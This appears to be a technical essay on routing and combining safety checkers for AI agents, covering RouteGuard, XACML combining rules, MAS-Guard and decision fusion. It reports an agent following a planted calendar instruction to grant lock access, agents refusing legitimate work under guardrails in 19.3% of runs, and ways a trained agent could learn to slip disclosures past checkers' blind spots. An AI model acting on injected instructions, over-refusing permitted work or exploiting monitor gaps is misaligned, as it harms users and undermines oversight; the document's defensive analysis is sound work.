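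One of these samples involves a cross-domain action. A user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give a friend named Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent tries to follow it. The sample is labelled agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, and each label belongs to a different expert in RouteGuard.

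The five experts divide the 15 categories like this:

| Expert | Categories it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks, copyright violations, sensitive information about organizations and governments |
| Physical harm | Violence, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; abuse of animals or children |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
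| Social risks | Hate speech, controversial politics, misinformation, sexual content |

None of the categories is specifically about personal privacy, so the rent payment would have no obvious expert. A company could add one, but it would have to write the rules and collect the examples itself.

Each expert is a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small safety model with 600 million parameters, which the researchers trained further on one domain to return nothing if an input was safe or if its only violations fell in other experts' domains. The router, another Qwen3Guard model in one of three sizes, generates a set of domains such as {agent, cyber}, or the empty set for an input it classifies as safe.

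If *R*(*x*) is the set of experts the router picks for input *x*, and *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the set of violations that expert *i* finds, the system's answer is the union of the findings:

*V*(*x*) = ∪<sub>i ∈ R(x)</sub> *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

The system returns "safe" if this union is empty. A violation found by one expert therefore still counts when the other experts find none, but the system misses violations in domains the router did not pick.

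### How RouteGuard compares with general checkers and simpler routers

Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with general checkers that they had trained on the same data, and with four simpler routers that sent inputs to the same five experts. They used 80% of the data from seven sources for training and the remaining 20% for testing. They kept two other sources entirely for a second test. The table shows the percentage of correct safe-or-unsafe decisions and the micro F1 score for naming the violated categories, which pools the results for all 15:

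| System | Safe or unsafe, familiar sources | Categories, familiar sources | Safe or unsafe, new sources | Categories, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard with the largest router | 89.19 | 72.21 | 87.09 | 53.00 |
| Best general checker on each measure | 89.17 | 71.84 | 84.77 | 46.38 |
| Best simpler router | 80.06 | 66.74 | 83.90 | 38.78 |
| Weakest simpler router | 71.33 | 55.41 | 79.53 | 19.34 |

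On familiar sources, RouteGuard and the best general checker are almost equally good at telling safe from unsafe, with a difference of 0.02 points, or about one of roughly 5,160 test samples. RouteGuard is slightly better at naming categories, and its lead grows to 6.6 points on new sources. Both new sources contain chatbot conversations or text for content moderation, so this lead may not extend to tool calls.

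The gap between routers is much larger. Since they all used the same specialists, the drop from 89% to 71–80% comes from the routing. A good set of specialists did worse than a single general checker when a poor router chose among them.

A further experiment supports the conclusion that specialization helps only when the router can tell which specialist a case needs. The researchers replaced the specialists with five general checkers, each trained on all categories from a different random starting point, and had a router choose among them. With the smallest router, picking two general checkers was slightly better than RouteGuard on one of the category scores. With a router of 4 billion parameters, RouteGuard outperformed the general checkers, which gained little from the larger router.

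Agent safety is the clearest case for specialists. The smallest specialist had an F1 score of 94.37, compared with 80.64 for a general checker of the same size and 83.12 for one 13 times as large. Specialists of the smallest size also led in cybersecurity (83.68 to 80.62) and physical harm (78.63 to 73.12). But the general checker was slightly ahead on non-violent misconduct and, at the largest size, also on social risks. These scores measure how well a checker names the category of harm in unsafe samples, so they don't show how many false alarms a specialist would raise on ordinary payments.

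The results support using a specialist for agent actions, but they are not a general reason to split every domain. Adding an expert for a new domain also required retraining the router on 20% of the data from all domains.

### The router judges harm before the specialists do

RouteGuard's training creates a problem that matters more for agents than for chatbots. If *V*\* is the set of categories an input actually violates and *D*<sub>i</sub> is the set that expert *i* covers, the router learns to produce

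*R*\*(*x*) = { *i* : *V*\* ∩ *D*<sub>i</sub> ≠ ∅ }

The router's correct output is the set of domains whose rules the input breaks. This set excludes domains that the input touches without breaking a rule, so it is empty for every safe input. The router therefore has to decide whether the input breaks any rules before a specialist has reviewed it.

Suppose a bank trained a router this way for its own five domains. For a payment with the note "December rent", the correct output would be the empty set. For "December rent, late because of Dr Okafor's bill", it would be {privacy}. To tell these apart, the router would have to identify Dr Okafor as an oncologist and recognize that the landlord should not learn of the treatment. But the bank has a privacy checker to make that judgment. If the router wrongly leaves out privacy, the payment never reaches the checker that would have caught the problem.

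In effect, RouteGuard's router is a general checker that can clear an input on its own. In the best-performing versions, it is also the largest model in the system, with 4 or 8 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion for each expert. Some of the system's accuracy may therefore come from the router's own judgment of harm. The published scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how many violations it missed because the router picked no expert or the wrong one.

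The design makes sense for a busy chatbot, where most messages are harmless and sending them all to specialists would waste computation. It is also hard to define what it would mean for a message to "touch" hate speech without containing any. For agent actions, the equivalent question is usually easier. The router can learn to produce

*T*(*x*) = { *i* : the action has an effect in domain *i* }

The rent payment involves privacy, whether its text names a month or a diagnosis, because it sends a stranger free text written by an agent with information about the tenant's health. The effect record already contains most of the information the router needs, and people can label training examples without deciding whether each disclosure was proper. The drawback is more calls to the privacy checker, many of them for payments that say only "December rent".

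### Fixed rules and types of action

The simplest way to produce *T*(*x*) is with fixed, written rules. For example, one rule might be that the privacy checker runs whenever text reaches anyone other than the user. MAS-Guard uses eligibility conditions of this sort. The company can read such rules, and the same record always leads to the same checkers. After an incident, an investigator can see at once why a checker did not run. Fixed rules fail when the record is wrong or when nobody foresaw a kind of effect, as happened when the AgentSpec rules caught almost nothing in an unfamiliar workplace.

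Another option is to route by the type of work. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) does this for coding agents. It derives 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures and groups them under five headings, such as running commands, changing the project and reporting results. Before using a tool, the agent identifies the type of work and loads the matching guardrails as written instructions. For example, one guardrail forbids weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task.

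The researchers ran each of 100 new tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. With the guardrails, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The average cost rose by only 2.5%. But in 19.3% of the guarded runs, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work, which never happened without the guardrails.

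These figures show that the guardrails helped, but not that the routing did, because no version loaded all 15 at once for comparison. The guardrails also only advise the agent and cannot block a call. The agent does its own routing, so if it misjudges what it is doing, it may load the wrong advice. A company that routes checkers by type of action should use separate software to do the routing. Type alone would still not be enough for the rent payment, because the label "payment" is correct but doesn't cover the disclosure.

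### Learned routers with a threshold

A learned router can detect effects that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a diagnosis appearing in a file name. For each checker, it estimates the probability *p* that the action touches the checker's domain, and it calls the checker if *p* exceeds a threshold that the company sets. A threshold of 0.5 is usually far too high.

Let *q* be the share of actions touching the domain that are harmful and that the checker would stop. Let *M* be the cost of one such harm, and *c* the cost of one call, including the false alarms it causes. The call is worth making when

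*p* > *c* / (*qM*)

Suppose one in 1,000 such actions is harmful and a harm costs $500 on average, so the expected loss is 50 cents per action. A call costs 0.2 cents in computing, and a 1% chance of a false alarm that takes $1 of someone's time adds 1 cent, for a total of 1.2 cents. The threshold is then 1.2 / 50, or 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but a threshold of a few per cent is typical when a miss costs much more than a call.

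With a threshold this low, the router's low estimates have to be accurate. If it assigns a 1% probability to actions that touch the domain 10% of the time, it will skip many calls that were worth making. Such errors are most likely on unfamiliar actions, because the router has few examples of them to learn from.

### The arithmetic of calling every checker

A router that picks each needed checker 95% of the time sounds reliable. But if an action needs two checkers and the router's misses are independent, it calls both only

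0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

or about 90% of the time. One in ten cross-domain actions would lack at least one of its checks. With three needed checkers, the figure falls to 86%. Dependence between the misses does not change the two-checker figure much, since it must lie between 90% and 95% in any case. To call both checkers 99% of the time with independent misses, the router would need a recall of about 99.5% for each.

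Calling all five checkers for every action removes these misses. If a company has 10,000 actions a day, of which 9,000 need one checker and 1,000 need two, then 11,000 calls are necessary. The router misses 5% of them, or 550. Calling every checker takes 50,000 calls, which is 39,550 more than the router makes, assuming it makes no unnecessary calls. At 0.2 cents each, the extra calls cost about $79 a day. If one in 1,000 missed calls would have prevented a harm, calling every checker prevents 0.55 harms a day and saves money when the average harm costs more than $144.

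If each extra call has the same 1% chance as before of a false alarm that costs $1, the extra calls produce about 396 false alarms a day, and the total cost rises to $475. Calling everything then breaks even at about $860 per harm. At $500 per harm, the false alarms turn it from a clear gain into a loss.

Whether to call every checker therefore depends mostly on how the checkers behave outside their own domains. Calling a sanctions checker on a calendar entry does almost no harm if it reliably returns "not applicable", but if it sometimes mistakes a colleague's surname for a listed person, the false alarms will soon annoy everyone. RouteGuard trained its experts to return nothing on cases that belonged to others, and any specialist that a company plans to call on every action needs similar training.

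Checkers can run in parallel, so calling all five delays the agent only as long as the slowest one takes. A learned router adds its own delay before any checker can start. But if one of the checkers is a person, having that person review every action is not feasible.

### One general checker with the full view

A single general checker needs no router, so a routing mistake can't leave it out. It can read the recipient and the text together, so it could in principle handle the clinic, the landlord and the lawyer without specialists having to exchange information. It is also simpler to run, and the GuardZoo results show that a well-trained one is as good as RouteGuard at telling safe from unsafe on familiar material.

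Its main weakness is that it may have learned a domain's rules less well, as the agent safety scores suggest. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having one model look up the rules before judging an action. The model works down a tree of policies, which the company can edit, to find the one that applies. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right place in the tree 93.10% of the time and gave the right safety judgment 93.72% of the time, with an average delay of 58 milliseconds.

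This makes a general checker fast and easy to update, but the model must still route each action, now to branches of the tree. If it follows the payments branch for the rent payment and never reaches the privacy branch, it will judge the payment only by payment rules. Hu and colleagues' safety score is slightly higher than their routing score, so the model must have judged some actions correctly after taking a wrong branch, which can happen by luck when there are only two possible answers. A company that uses this method should check that the model can collect rules from several branches for one action.

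The general checker also needs nearly the whole effect record, including the diagnosis. This adds a place where the tenant's data could leak, though there would be more such places if all five specialists received the full record.

### A reasonable arrangement

A company with only a handful of domains can combine these methods. Fixed rules on the effect record set the minimum list of checkers, so a payment with free text always goes to both the payments and privacy checkers. A learned router may add checkers to this list but never remove any. If the rules and the router each miss 5% of the needed checker calls, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss about 2.6%.

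Checkers that use little compute and don't flag actions outside their domains can run on every action, so the router doesn't need to select them. A general checker can also run on every action, like the shared expert in *DeepSeek-V4*, and look for harmful combinations that no specialist covers. The router then mainly decides when to call slow models, noisy checkers and people. With 50 domains instead of five, calling every checker becomes less attractive and the quality of the router matters more.

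### Unfamiliar actions

Every router eventually receives an action it cannot classify, such as a call to a newly installed tool or a script whose effects the record lists as "unknown". RouteGuard has no separate output for such actions, so it can assign the empty set, which means "safe", to an input that resembles nothing in its training data.

*Route Before Response* (2026) describes a better default, developed for customer-service software. The software may act only on items in a fixed register, and if it cannot match a request to a specific item, it marks the request as unresolved instead of choosing one anyway. A router for checkers can similarly return the empty set only if the effect record is complete and shows no effect in any domain, as when an agent reads the current time. If an entry is unknown or the tool has no declaration, the router marks the action as unresolved.

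An unresolved action should by default go to every checker, including the general one, with a note of what is unknown. If the action can be undone, the company may let it run once every checker has permitted it or answered "not applicable", provided at least one has permitted it. If it cannot be undone, or if every checker answers "not applicable", the action should wait for a person. That person can then add the tool to the register with a list of its effects, so that the next call of the same kind goes to the right checkers automatically.

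## Combining the checkers' verdicts

After the router sends the rent payment to the payments and privacy checkers, the system must combine their two verdicts into one decision. Designers of access control, the software that decides who may open a file or change a record, faced this problem long before agents existed. Their best-known solution is XACML, a language that lets several departments write separate policies that apply to the same request. The XACML standard, published by OASIS, defines the verdicts a policy can return and the rules for combining them. Most of this also works for checkers, except the way XACML treats "not applicable" verdicts.

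### The standard rules

An XACML policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, which match the checkers' four verdicts. Indeterminate, the equivalent of "cannot tell", means an error kept the policy from reaching an answer, for example because a fact was missing or a database didn't respond.

XACML 3.0, which dates from 2013, includes these combining rules:

- Deny-overrides denies a request if any policy denies it.
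- Permit-overrides permits a request if any policy permits it.
- First-applicable goes through the policies in their written order and adopts the first permit or deny. Firewalls usually work this way.
- Only-one-applicable adopts the verdict of the single policy that covers the request, and returns Indeterminate if several do.
- Permit-unless-deny permits everything that no policy denies.
- Deny-unless-permit denies everything that no policy permits. The name sounds strict, but one permit is enough.

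In the table below, the payments checker always permits the rent payment, and only the privacy checker's verdict changes:

| Combining rule | Privacy denies | Privacy answers "not applicable" | Privacy cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | deny | permit | cannot tell |
| Permit-overrides | permit | permit | permit |
| First-applicable, payments first | permit | permit | permit |
| First-applicable, privacy first | deny | permit | cannot tell |
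| Only-one-applicable | cannot tell | permit | cannot tell |
| Permit-unless-deny | deny | permit | permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | permit | permit | permit |

Every rule permits the payment in the middle column, even deny-overrides, which people usually choose for safety. The privacy checker might classify a call to `send_money` as a payment and return "not applicable". Deny-overrides then skips that verdict, finds the payments checker's permit and lets the diagnosis through, although no checker has approved the disclosure. RouteGuard's union of findings has the same weakness, because an expert with no findings leaves the union unchanged.

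Ignoring "not applicable" verdicts makes sense in ordinary access control. A policy on payroll files has no bearing on a request for the holiday calendar, and the policy's author has usually defined its scope exactly. But a language-model checker has to judge whether an action falls within its domain, and it can get this wrong.

### A permit from the owner of every effect

The effect record offers a way out, because it lists what somebody has to approve. Let *E* be the set of listed effects that the company wants checked before the action, let *o*(*e*) be the checker that belongs to the owner of effect *e*, and let *v* be a checker's verdict. The system permits the action only if

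*v*(*o*(*e*)) = permit for every *e* in *E*, and no checker denies

For the rent payment, *E* contains a transfer and a disclosure. The payments checker's permit covers the transfer. If the privacy checker returns "not applicable", the disclosure has no permit and the system holds the payment. The system should also log the contradiction, since either the record or the checker is wrong about what the payment does. The cybersecurity checker can return "not applicable" without causing a hold, as long as the record lists no effect in its domain.

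This rule depends on the record, so if the record omits the disclosure, the payments checker's permit is again enough. *E* must also exclude effects that an owner reviews only afterwards, such as the long-term patterns that anti-money-laundering staff look for. Otherwise, no payment would go out.

For years, XACML could not express this simple requirement. *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that the standard of the time could not express even the two-policy version, "permit only if both permit". The paper listed several other missing rules, including strong consensus, which permits a request only if every policy permits it and reports a conflict if any policy returns "not applicable". With five checkers, strong consensus would hold the rent payment if the cybersecurity checker correctly returned "not applicable". The required-owner rule avoids this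 by requiring consensus only among the owners of listed effects.

Li and colleagues also designed a language that can state such rules, partly by counting verdicts. But a count alone can't replace the list of owners. A rule that requires two permits would accept one from the payments checker and one from the sanctions checker, even if no checker had permitted the disclosure.

A builder can assemble the rule from standard parts of XACML 3.0. They can wrap each required checker in deny-unless-permit, which turns "not applicable" into a denial, and then combine the results with deny-overrides. But this also turns "cannot tell" into a denial, so the system loses the chance to supply a missing fact.

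OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) adds an optional rule, on-permit-apply-second, that mostly avoids this. If the first policy permits, the second policy's verdict becomes the result. With the privacy checker first and the payments checker second, the result is a permit only if both permit. If the privacy checker denies, the result is "not applicable", so the software enforcing the decision must refuse anything other than a permit.

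OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), the draft successor to XACML, lists seven combining rules. Users may define their own, but none of the seven requires a permit from every policy. A team that adopts one of them unchanged should therefore test what happens when the responsible checker returns "not applicable".

### When a checker cannot tell

When an error makes a policy's result Indeterminate, XACML 3.0 records whether the policy could otherwise have returned only a denial, only a permit, or either. This addresses a problem that Li and colleagues found in version 2.0, where deny-overrides treated any policy with an error as a denial. In their example, one policy permits a request, and a second contains a denial rule that doesn't apply and a permit rule that fails with an error. Version 2.0 denies the request even though neither policy could have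 denied it. Version 3.0 permits it because the failed rule could only have produced a permit.

Li and colleagues propose a general method that treats an error as a set of possible verdicts and works out the decision for each. Suppose the privacy checker cannot determine whether "Dr Okafor's bill" reveals an illness. If the payments checker has already denied the payment because the landlord's account number changed, the system will deny it whatever the privacy verdict would have been. The system doesn't need to look up the doctor and can avoid handling more of the tenant's medical information. If the payments checker has permitted the payment, the decision depends on the missing fact, so the system has to look it up.

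XACML also lets an Indeterminate response list the missing facts, so the enforcing software can resend the request with them included. The policy engine must not list a fact it has already received as missing, which prevents an endless exchange.

If nobody can supply the fact, "cannot tell" should be treated as no permit. The payment then waits for a person to decide, because the disclosure cannot be undone. XACML allows for enforcement software that blocks an action unless the result is "permit", and for software that allows an action unless the result is "deny". The first kind is the right choice here, but it does not fix the problem in the table's middle column, because deny-overrides has already combined "permit" and "not applicable" into "permit" before the software receives the result.

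### Opposite rules within one organization

One combining rule may not suit all the information a company handles. *Resolving Policy Conflicts* (Fatema and Chadwick, 2014) gives the example of a university that holds degree certificates and scholarship awards. The university refuses to show a certificate unless the graduate has allowed it, so the graduate's permit must override the university's denial. It publishes scholarship awards unless the student objects, as a student with a hardship scholarship might, so the student's denial must override the university's permit.

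XACML attaches one combining rule to a set of policies. To handle both cases, the university would have to split its own policy and every student's policy by document type, then reassemble the pieces. Fatema and Chadwick keep each policy whole and choose the combining rule when a request arrives. Their system searches an ordered list of instructions, first from the law, then from the data's issuer, the person the data is about, and the organization that holds it. The first instruction that matches the request determines the rule.

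The tenant's payments also need both rules. By default, the company should keep her diagnosis out of payment texts, but her consent can override this for the clinic. The company can include the rent month unless she objects. In both cases, the company's default and the tenant's wishes concern the same effect, so one can reasonably override the other. Permit-overrides would be dangerous between payments and privacy, because a permit for the transfer would also approve the disclosure. A system can therefore combine the policies on each effect first, using whichever rule suits that effect, and then require a permit for every effect. Choosing a combining rule does not settle who should prevail when two owners disagree about the same action.

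### Why votes and averages fail

Suppose all five specialists review the rent payment, and each answers only "permit" or "deny". The payments, fraud, sanctions and cybersecurity specialists find nothing wrong in their own domains and permit it, but the privacy specialist denies it. A majority vote permits the payment by four to one. So does the strictest majority rule that Li and colleagues list, which requires permits from more than two-thirds of the policies.

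Majority voting works when the voters judge the same question and make independent mistakes. If three privacy checkers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right in

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

or 97.2% of cases. But if only one of five checkers has rules on disclosure and the other four permit every text, the majority catches no improper disclosures, however good that one checker is. Adding more specialists from other domains makes this worse.

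Averaging the scores has the same defect. If four checkers give the rent payment a score of 1 and the privacy checker gives it 0, the average is 0.8, which would pass a threshold of 0.75. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its framework for judging the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly identify a cooling failure in a reactor but recommend a step that only a supervisor may take. The framework puts each proposed action through a series of gates on the completeness of its record, the evidence, the hazard, the authority to act and the physical consequences. It gives no overall score to an action that fails any gate, and it ranks the rest by usefulness.

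Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. Similarly, an agent that asks the tenant about a doubtful text has acted well, even though the rent is still unpaid. ADMITBench so far covers only two simulated plant settings, a reactor and a distillation column, and the white paper does not provide evidence that its method prevents accidents. The argument for gates over averages is sound without such evidence, because a good cash-flow check does not undo the leak of a diagnosis.

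### The most restrictive verdict in a working system

MAS-Guard uses a strict combining rule. Each of its experts answers yes or no on whether it has found a violation, and the configuration turns a "yes" into an intervention. The system blocks when an expert finds planted instructions, and asks for confirmation when one finds a consequential tool call that the user didn't request. A separate system layer compares messages with a charter, the developer's written description of an agent's role and limits. Some of its checks are deterministic code, such as a test for a forbidden route between two agents. Others are semantic, meaning a model judges the content.

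When checkers disagree, Kachuee and colleagues apply the most restrictive intervention rather than taking a majority vote or using another model to decide. "Reflect", which sends the agent feedback, ranks just above "allow" in restrictiveness.

They tested the system on six benchmarks with three agent models. The attacks included planted instructions, compromised agents, privacy leaks and puzzles hidden in documents to waste the agent's computation. Utility is a measure of success on tasks without an attack:

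| Agent model | Attack success without guard | Attack success with MAS-Guard | Relative reduction | Utility without guard | Utility with MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 82.3% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 86.3% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 71.5% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

For each model, MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success of the nine defences tested. Some other defences had lower attack success on particular benchmarks but prevented more useful work. On Agent Security Bench with Grok-4.3, ToolSafe cut attack success to 1.0% but had only 49.1% utility, while MAS-Guard had 13.8% attack success and 65.2% utility.

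The researchers then removed one layer at a time, using GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent. The table shows attack success overall and on two of the benchmarks, AgentLeak, which tests for privacy leaks, and OverThink, which uses the time-wasting puzzles:

| Configuration | All six benchmarks | AgentLeak | OverThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 27.1% | 23.1% | 34.5% |
| All layers | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
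| Without the local experts | 22.0% | 5.0% | 34.8% |
| Without the semantic checks | 7.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the deterministic checks | 5.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The local experts provide nearly all the protection measured by the overall score, largely because of OverThink, which supplies about a third of the attacks but about 70% of the increase in that score when the local experts are removed. On AgentLeak, removing the local experts changes nothing, while removing the semantic checks more than doubles the leaks. A company that used the overall score to decide which layer to drop could therefore remove the semantic checks, which protect its customers' privacy.

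In one AgentLeak case, an assistant tried to send a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number. The local experts allowed the message, but the semantic check blocked it. The system followed the most restrictive verdict, so the number stayed private. However, the charters for this benchmark came from each scenario's lists of permitted and forbidden fields. The result shows that the checks can enforce a complete privacy policy, but a company would have to write that policy first.

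Kachuee and colleagues also did not simulate users who answer confirmation requests. The system withheld any action that needed approval, so a real user who approves too readily could let more attacks through.

In its published form, MAS-Guard would probably not stop the rent payment. The expert on unintended tool calls checks whether the call serves the user's request, which it does. Its description of the proposed call leaves out the arguments, so it would have no subject line to judge. If no other check finds a violation, the combined decision is "allow", because the rule starts from "allow" and only a violation can change it. The current version also lets the event pass when the system layer's checks run out of time, because it cancels them. A company that adopts the most restrictive verdict should therefore also require that every owner has returned a permit.

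### What to return to the agent

"Reflect" suits the rent payment better than a block, because the agent can remove the diagnosis and try again. But the ordering ranks confirmation above correction, so if the privacy checker requires a correction and another checker requires confirmation, the tenant has to approve a text that the agent should have fixed first. It would be better to return the correction to the agent, run all the checks on the new call and then ask for any approval still needed.

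XACML has a similar option called an obligation, an action the enforcing software must carry out along with the decision. A privacy policy could permit the payment but require the software to replace the payment's subject line with "December rent". The system would have to check the rewritten call again before executing it.

The agent also needs a full list of the objections. XACML's deny-overrides can stop at the first denial, which saves time but may hide other objections. The agent could then fix the subject line and have its next attempt denied because the amount is also wrong. Misra and colleagues recommend reporting the complete set of failed checks as well as the first one. For agents that can correct their own calls, this is usually worth the extra computation.

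### The price of strictness

When one denial is enough to stop an action, every checker's false alarms count. If *n* checkers each raise a false alarm on a fraction *f* of good actions, and their mistakes are independent, the fraction of good actions that they stop is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>

If five checkers each have a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a given action is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A task with ten actions gives the checkers 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so they would needlessly interrupt 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of such tasks at least once, even though each checker sounds accurate on its own.

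To interrupt no more than 10% of ten-action tasks, five independent checkers would each need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. Kachuee and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 1% of harmless development examples when they tuned their experts' instructions. At that rate, the five checkers would interrupt 39% of ten-action tasks.

Reliable "not applicable" verdicts greatly reduce interruptions. If only two of the five checkers have anything to judge in each action and the others never object, the share of interrupted tasks falls from 64% to 33%. If all five checkers instead raise their false alarms on exactly the same actions, they stop only 2% of good actions and interrupt 18% of tasks. But checkers that share false alarms often miss the same bad actions too, so the lower interruption rate is not a reason to build them all on the same model.

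How much a checker's objection disrupts the work depends on who has to resolve it. The agent may need only a second to rewrite a subject line, while a request for human approval that arrives at midnight may delay a rent payment by a day. A company can therefore tolerate more false alarms from a checker whose objections the agent can resolve alone.

### Weighing checkers that judge the same question

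A company may want several checkers to judge the same point, such as whether a text improperly reveals an illness. Weighting their answers equally wastes information if some checkers are more accurate than others. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) solved this problem for sensors that each send a yes-or-no decision to a central processor. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* describes the solution as a weighted average of the sensors' decisions, with weights that depend on each sensor's error rates.

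Let *d* be the share of improper texts that a checker flags, and *f* the share of proper texts that it flags by mistake. A flag multiplies the odds that the text is improper by *d*/*f*, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the system can multiply these factors, called likelihood ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms as weights.

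Consider one large privacy model and two small ones:

| Checker | Improper texts flagged | Proper texts flagged | Ratio after a flag | Ratio after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 90% | 2% | 45 | 0.10 |
| Each small model | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

If one text in 100 is improper, the odds start at 1 to 99. When only the large model flags a text, they become

(1/99) × 45 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.09

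which is a probability of about 8%. When only the two small models flag it, the odds are

(1/99) × 0.10 × 6 × 6 ≈ 0.037

or a probability of 3.6%. If an improper disclosure costs $500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $25, the system should deny the payment when the odds exceed 25/500, or 0.05. It therefore denies the first payment and permits the second. A majority vote would do the opposite.

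The formula also confirms that specialists should not vote outside their domains. If the payments checker flags 2% of texts whether or not they reveal an illness, its ratio is 1 with or without a flag, so its verdict on that question changes nothing. Weighing is therefore useful for combining the verdicts of checkers within one domain into a single verdict for the owner of the effect. The required-owner rule can then combine the owners' verdicts.

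Correlated errors can reverse the result by letting a redundant checker outweigh the best one. Suppose the company adds a third small model, and all three turn out to be copies that always give the same answer. The large model flags a text and the small ones do not. A system that treats the copies as independent multiplies by 0.44 three times and gets odds of 0.04, which is below the threshold, so it sends the payment. But three identical answers provide only as much evidence as one, so the correct odds are (1/99) × 45 × 0.44, or 0.20, and the system should have denied the payment.

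*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the formula to correlated decisions. The extended formula requires the correlations within every group of two or more detectors, and five detectors have 26 such groups. A company would have to estimate these correlations separately for harmful and acceptable actions, although it may have few examples of harm. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, add that finding the best rules for the individual sensors is generally intractable when their observations depend on each other. A company can instead count checkers that are nearly identical as one, or measure how often each combination of answers occurs with harmful actions.

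Even the individual error rates may be unknown. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates them by comparing each detector's decisions with the combined decision of the others. This is reasonable for sensors that detect the same signal, but risky for specialists. If only one checker recognizes Northgate as a cancer clinic, the others will disagree with its correct alarms, and the system will count those alarms as mistakes and give that checker less weight. Labels from people who know the domain cost more, but they avoid this error.

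### If the verdict becomes a training reward

A company with these checkers may also want to use them to train its agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. If the combined verdict is used as the reward, the rule for combining verdicts affects what the agent learns to do as well as which actions are allowed.

Training an agent on the average of the checkers' scores gives it a reason to sacrifice one domain. Suppose five checkers give scores from 0 to 1. A payment that discloses a diagnosis gets 1 from four of them and 0 from the privacy checker, for an average of 0.8. A payment that leaves out the diagnosis gets 0.75 from all five because they find it slightly unclear. Training on the average would favour the first payment, but training on the lowest score would favour the second, by 0.75 to 0.

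Permits alone are also a poor reward, since an agent that never pays anything breaks no rule on payments or privacy. The reward needs to include success at the task. One simple design gives the agent *s* for a completed task that every required owner permits, 0 for holding the payment to ask the tenant, and −*c* for a denial. An agent that maximizes this reward will send a doubtful text if its chance of a permit is greater than

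*c* / (*s* + *c*)

If *s* and *c* are both 1, a 50% chance is enough. If *s* is 1 and *c* is 9, the agent needs a 90% chance. A verdict of "cannot tell" should not earn *s*, or the agent may learn to write texts that the checker cannot interpret.

The agent still responds to its chance of getting a permit, which differs from the chance that the text is proper. Suppose an untrained agent writes 1,000 improper texts and the privacy checker catches 900 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 900, the checker catches none of the 100 that remain. The agent is safer, but the checker's recall on the agent's improper texts has fallen from 90% to zero. If the remaining texts also help the agent complete tasks, training may make them more common.

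Combining several checkers does not prevent this if they share a blind spot, because they will all permit a text that exploits it. The effect record can have a blind spot too. If it never lists disclosures made through file names, the agent can avoid a penalty by moving the diagnosis from the subject line to an attachment's name. A company that trains on its checkers' verdicts should therefore keep at least one privacy checker out of training, preferably one built on a different model, and use it to review the trained agent's actions.

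## Settling disagreement between checkers

When the payments checker permits the rent payment and the privacy checker denies it, the required-owner rule holds the payment. That prevents the disclosure, but the rent is still due and the objection is unresolved. The right next step depends on why the checkers disagree, and the verdicts "permit" and "deny" don't include the reasons.

### Four causes

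Many disagreements are not disputes at all. In the rent payment, one checker approved the payee and the other objected to the note, and both were right. Other disagreements come from a wrong fact, a missing fact or two rules that nobody can obey at once:

| Cause | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The checkers answered different questions | Payments permits the payee, privacy denies the note | Change the part that drew the denial |
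| They dispute a fact | Payments lists "Northgate Services" as the clinic, privacy takes it for a debt collector | Look up who holds the account |
| Their rules conflict | One rule requires the tenant's date of birth in a transfer abroad, another forbids sending it | A precedence rule, or a person with authority over both domains |
| One checker cannot tell | Privacy doesn't know what Dr Okafor treats | Supply the missing fact |

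Software can do most of this sorting if each checker returns its verdict along with the effect it judged, the facts it relied on and the rule it applied. If the effects differ, the checkers answered different questions. If the effect is the same but the facts differ, someone has to look up the disputed fact. If the effect and the facts are the same but the checkers' rules lead to opposite verdicts, the conflict is real.

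A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so the system should test that reason. For example, it can tell the privacy checker that the account belongs to the clinic and run the check again. If the checker still denies the action, the account holder's identity was not the real obstacle.

### From a small repair to a person's decision

Changing the action is usually the easiest solution. The agent deletes four words from the subject line, and every required checker reviews the new call from the beginning, because a rewrite can introduce new problems. A subject line such as "December rent, late for medical reasons" omits the chemotherapy but still discloses too much. The agent may shorten a note on its own, but it should not change the payee or the amount without asking the tenant.

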